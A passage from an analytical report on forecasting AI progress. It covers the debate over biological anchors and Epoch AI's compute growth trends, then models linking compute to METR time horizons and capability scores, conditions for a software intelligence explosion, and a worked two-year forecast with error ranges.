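He also expects a well-designed machine to need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. A fast sequential processor can imitate slow parallel parts by working through them in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. Some tasks may therefore take far fewer operations on a chip than in neurons.

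Yudkowsky tests Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve against history. If the computation needed halves every two to three years, methods became only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the hardware could then have matched any AI system of 2021, which he finds absurd. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him, since they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone reduced the computation needed by far more than a factor of 50 at the scale of computation used in 2023.

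His own technical guesses did less well. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4, but it also benefited from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test his claim exactly. He also doubted that mixture-of-experts models were a promising approach, but they are now common. Their success still fits his broader argument, because they changed how much computation a model of a given size uses.

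### The defence of the report

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, answers that Yudkowsky attacked a claim the report didn't make. Karnofsky quotes Cotra's argument that once developers can afford one workable route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. A new method would bring AI earlier than the model suggests. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses critics had raised with him but still finds the method useful for setting a limit on AI timelines.

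Cotra thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the short run, when data or testing might limit developers, and understate it in the long run, when developers might have found another way to build it. She treated the result as a rough central estimate.

Yudkowsky replies that a limit of this kind holds only if the expensive route works. If a brain-sized network trained with 10^30 FLOP would still fall short of human ability, being able to afford it sets no limit on the date. Karnofsky thinks something close to current methods probably would work with enough compute and decades of improvement. Their underlying disagreement is about whether such methods would work, and biology can't settle it. Yudkowsky also concedes that it is somewhat fair to complain that he can't easily call the forecast both uninformative and predictably too late.

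Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about the record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict strong AI in thirty years. The forecasts described here only partly fit it. Cotra's was for 32 years ahead and Moravec's 1998 forecast was for up to 32, but Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast were each for about 22. Karnofsky gives Moravec's earlier forecast as 2010 to 2020 and considers it impressive compared with the common view that human-level AI was nowhere near. But that period has passed, and the hardware Moravec predicted arrived early while the intelligence did not, so being roughly right about the decade would involve a good deal of luck.

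### Dates, bounds or neither

Estimates of the brain's computing speed don't predict when computers will match people, because computers have passed most of the proposed speeds without matching people at everything. The estimates also don't set a minimum speed for particular abilities. A 70-billion-parameter model producing 57 tokens a second writes much faster than a person, but it does only about 8×10^12 operations a second, which is below Carlsmith's range.

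The training anchors set an upper limit on the computation required only if current methods would succeed at that scale. This is untested, because no known training run has come near the neural-network anchors. Converting the limit into a date also requires an assumption about how fast available computation will grow. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since steady exponential growth eventually reaches any amount of computation.

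Estimates based on the brain are most useful against the claim that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of hardware. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why a data centre with a million accelerators could never do what a 20-watt brain does. The estimates are much less useful for predicting whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, because reasonable disagreement about algorithmic progress alone can move the date by about a decade.

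## Forecasts that extrapolate computing power today

Forecasters can now measure how fast AI hardware and training runs are growing, so they no longer have to start from the brain. The growth rates range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year, depending on what the forecaster counts. Predicting a capability from any of these rates requires several more assumptions. With realistic errors at each step, a two-year forecast that starts from hardware has a wider range than one that extrapolates from earlier test scores.

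### How fast computing power is growing

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Measured since | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months | 2020 | 4- to 6-fold |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | August 2024 | 2.3- to 5.1-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2024 | — |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months | 2023 | — |
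| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 8 months | — | — |

All five rates come from Epoch AI. The range for training runs is its 90 percent interval for leading language models. Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

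The trend for the largest data centre is based on ten record-holding measurements. Epoch AI expects most of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth and most of its dates to be within three months. It added random errors of that size to the data 1,000 times, and 90 percent of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1. In June 2026 it projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. It later listed the site at about 1.5 million, though the site may have expanded in the meantime.

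Training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips unless developers take a larger share of the chips or train for longer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they used a quarter of that for final training runs, those runs took about 6 percent of the world's total. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100 percent in four years.

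A single site would run out of capacity sooner. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached 4.6×10^27 FLOP by late November 2026, which is what all of Colossus 2 could perform in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. By July 2027 the trend would require 1.25×10^28 FLOP, which would occupy the site for eight months, and Epoch AI does not expect a much larger site before the second half of 2027. Developers could link several sites, but so far they have done this only for smaller runs.

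### Power, money and memory

The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. At New Carlisle's ratios, it would need 5.8 gigawatts and cost $185 billion. Newer chips do more computation per watt and per dollar, so the real figures should be lower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of all the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, similar to that of New York State.

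Money may limit growth before power does. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same rate. The memory shortage that ITPro describes could also limit the number of accelerators and the size of the model each can hold, but its effect on the growth rates above is harder to estimate.

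### The assumptions between hardware and capability

To turn one of these trends into a capability forecast, a forecaster has to assume that:

- the hardware trend continues until the forecast date
- developers keep using the same share of the hardware for one training run, at the same utilisation and for the same length of time
- methods improve at a known rate
- each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability
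- the ability score still corresponds to useful work

On the ability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ability rose by 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute within the Llama families. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, it should add 0.39 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27 units a year. Better methods add about 0.30, for a total of 0.57.

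Leading models actually gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The close match is weak support for the forecasting method, because Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods by subtracting the effect of compute from the measured gains, so the two parts were bound to add up to roughly the right total.

### A model that ties time horizons to compute

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while developers' computing power also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a model in which growth in compute drives growth in the time horizon. It starts from two equations:

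time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F can be any smooth function. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. λ sets how much progress speeds up when researchers run more experiments.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires A to grow λ ÷ β times as fast as E. The first equation makes the time horizon grow γ times as fast as effective compute, where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1 percent rise in effective compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, then

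growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Growth here means doublings per year, so compute that doubles each year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples. Because the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within each combination of family and test, and 95 percent after an adjustment for models trained on more text than is optimal for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, or about four times as long when the ability scale is used instead. The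 comparison covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The results also showed some levelling off among the largest models.

One study compared OpenAI's research compute with the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025 and found that the two grew at nearly the same rate. It then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. If time horizons kept growing at their past rate, a model would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029. With the projected slowdown, this would happen in 2033. Reaching 80 percent reliability on one-month tasks would be delayed by seven years.

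A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose the horizon is three hours and doubles every seven months for two years, then every 14 months. It reaches a 40-hour work week after 28 months instead of 26, and a 167-hour work month after 57 months instead of 41.

If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are much longer. In a version of the model with diminishing returns to compute, AI becomes able to complete one-week tasks with 50 percent reliability seven years late instead of two.

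The main model leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The model also leaves out the time developers take to turn new hardware into a finished product, and its compute totals exclude inference. Most importantly, more research labour has no effect in the main model, so AI systems can't speed up research by replacing researchers. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research would therefore reject the model.

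The evidence that compute causes the growth is also limited. The growth rates of two steady exponential trends always have a constant ratio, whether or not one trend causes the other. A slowdown in compute growth would be a much better test, because the model predicts that growth in time horizons would slow by the same proportion.

### Forecasts that leave hardware out

A forecaster can avoid most of these assumptions by extending the trend in capability. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025 and projected an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. However, their formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks, for an ability of 4.4, so the conversion adds a large error even when the ability forecast is right.

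This forecast was about right in its first year. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier, or about 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues' trend corresponds to 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used to set the scale.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared how well training compute and release date predict benchmark scores. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the older models' scores and predicted those of the newer ones. Across all the models, predictions from compute had a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for release date. Large and small models come out at the same time, so release date alone doesn't distinguish them.

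The researchers then looked only at the best models of each period. Some of their methods predicted a benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a weighted average of other benchmark scores or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

| Method | Typical error using compute | Typical error using release date |
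|---|---|---|
| Predict the score directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Predict average ability first | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Predict the Chatbot Arena rating first | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |

Release date did better in both two-step methods. At the frontier, it probably stands in for both compute and methods, since compute grows and methods improve over time. However, there were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Release dates also have the advantage of being public.

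Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. They predicted that by January 2026 a model with simple tools would solve 54 percent of the problems and the best specially tuned agent would solve 87 percent. Anthropic reported 77.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two simple tools in September 2025, and 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

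By these results, the forecasts were about 6 points too high for tuned agents and at least 23 points too low for simple ones. The researchers had warned that their method ignored the growing use of long reasoning. Models that reason at length need less help from specially designed software, which may be why most of the expected gap between the two kinds of agent did not appear.

### The acceleration of 2024

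If training compute drives capability, a change in the growth rate of one should appear in the other. Ho and colleagues found that ability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The evidence for this acceleration is suggestive at best, because their method also found one 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none, and the real change fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. METR's time horizons show a similar change, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

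For training compute alone to cause this, it would have had to grow roughly 36-fold a year instead of fivefold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, so gaining an additional 0.34 units a year requires a yearly growth factor about 7 times larger. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in April 2024 to about 2×10^27 FLOP by July 2025. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used a quarter of that.

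The hardware data show no jump of this size either. Growth in chip sales slowed between 2023 and 2024. The largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025. But the two studies count different things, and the faster rate is still much less than double the slower one. Epoch AI reports a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, which doesn't rule out a change in 2024 but gives no sign of one.

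Reasoning models explain more of the acceleration. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. The scores of individual models give a rough picture of the timing:

| Period | From | To | Gain in ability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | GPT-4 (1.60) | Claude 3 Opus (1.67) | 0.07 |
| March to October 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (1.67) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (1.97) | 0.47 |
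| October 2024 to August 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (1.97) | GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.86 |

Progress had sped up before the first reasoning models appeared and was fastest afterward. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o, which reportedly has the same base model. On the Llama slope, a gain that large would take 20 times as much pretraining compute. Reasoning also uses hardware, but a forecaster who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have missed the largest change in pace in the record.

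The acceleration in time horizons is also a problem for the model that ties them to compute, because the model depends on steady growth in both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's updated figures, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023. If growth in research compute didn't speed up by the same proportion, the ratio between the two growth rates is not constant.

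### Whether compute limits automated research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. If AI could take over most research, progress might speed up without more chips, and forecasts based on hardware would be too low. Economists call such a speedup a software intelligence explosion if it sustains itself.

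The argument that compute will prevent it is that researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this argument. Tadepalli calculates from their results that the gains between 2012 and 2023 that didn't depend on larger training runs amount to only about 9 percent a year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might be limited to gains of that kind.

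Better software, however, lets the same chips do more research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives two conditions for an explosion with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up everything else. The computing power needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, or the chips will have to spread the same amount of work over more and more tasks.

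For the second condition, the test is

return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

A return above 1 means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles the work each chip can do, which is enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. His corresponding estimate for automating tasks is 3.45. He bases it on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do.

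When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws, and uncertainty about its growth mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

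The result also depends on how fast research effort grows. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Using that figure instead of 2.4-fold would raise the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 2. Keeping 2.4-fold but using the 9 percent estimate of efficiency growth would lower it to about 0.1. The two estimates of staff growth may cover different periods, but either change alone would settle the answer, and the two changes point in opposite directions.

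Tadepalli's calculation counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't address the argument about experiments. He names compute for experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion but leaves it out of the model. The disagreement therefore depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. If ten times as many researchers could get the same results from a tenth of the experiments, compute would hardly limit them. Published estimates of how easily research labour can replace compute range from not at all to quite easily.

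### Finer measures of hardware

Forecasters could also try to improve the first step by measuring hardware in more detail. The number of chips, the simplest measure, leaves out how fast each chip is. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, increased its shipments of them by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to about 800,000, while the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

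H100-equivalents correct for this. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity is a finer measure because it also separates chips by design and includes memory and the links between chips. The index is better for forecasting how many agents the world can run, since peak 8-bit speed understated a year's growth in inference capacity by a factor of 1.8.

The case for finer hardware data is weaker when forecasting how capable the best model will be. An error of the same size in training compute changes predicted ability by only 0.1 units on the Llama slope, and uncertainty about methods is several times as large after one year. Finer data might help more with reinforcement learning, where generating attempts depends on memory as well as arithmetic, but a forecaster would need to know which chips each developer used for that stage.

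Those data are scarce. Epoch AI's data-centre listing covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing power from electrical capacity and the efficiency of the chips the company usually buys, so a breakdown by chip design would often just restate that estimate in more detail. A back-test like the one by Pimpale and colleagues could show whether a finer measure predicts scores better than plain FLOP. Until someone runs one, better records of how developers divide their chips between training, experiments and inference look more useful than better descriptions of the chips.

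### A two-year forecast with its errors

Suppose a forecaster in September 2026 wants to predict how far the best model will improve by September 2028, starting from the size of the largest data centre. Growth of 3.3-fold a year makes the site 10.9 times as large. If training compute grows in proportion, then

gain in ability = 0.39 × log₁₀(10.9) + 2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.0

The first term is the effect of compute, and the second is the effect of two years of better methods. The table shows how much the result changes when each input moves to the edge of its plausible range. The factor-of-3 range for the use of the site is an assumption, and the other ranges come from Epoch AI's simulations and the Llama families.

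| Step | Central value | Range | Approximate effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest site | 3.3-fold a year | 2.3- to 5.1-fold | ±0.14 |
| Share of the site used, length of run and utilisation | no change | 3-fold either way | ±0.19 |
| Ability per tenfold increase in compute | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.46 | ±0.09 |
| Gain from better methods | 0.30 a year | 0.1 to 0.5 | ±0.40 |

If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives ±0.47. The forecast is a gain of about 0.5 to 1.5 units, which would put the best model at roughly 180 to 200 ECI points, compared with 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Even perfect knowledge of the hardware and how developers used it would reduce the error only from ±0.47 to ±0.41.

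The range is much wider when expressed as time horizons. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a gain of 1.0 multiplies the time horizon by 40, so the range of gains corresponds to increases of 7-fold to about 230-fold. The formula is also uncertain, since tests by Whitfill and colleagues imply a smaller increase in the horizon for the same compute. Allowing for that widens the range to between 5-fold and 300-fold, or a doubling time of 3 to 10 months.

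Extending the ability trend without any hardware data gives a gain of 1.1 units, with a range of 0.9 to 1.3. This range is narrower than the hardware forecast's because extending the trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue, while the hardware forecast is meant to account for each cause separately.

The hardware forecast is more useful when the forecaster expects the hardware trend to change. If the site's growth rate halved, to 1.8-fold a year, the gain in the sum above would fall only from 1.0 to 0.8, because methods would keep improving at the same pace. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, improving methods requires compute for experiments, so if research compute slowed as much as the site, the gain would fall to 0.5. The time horizon would then grow about 6-fold in two years instead of 19-fold.
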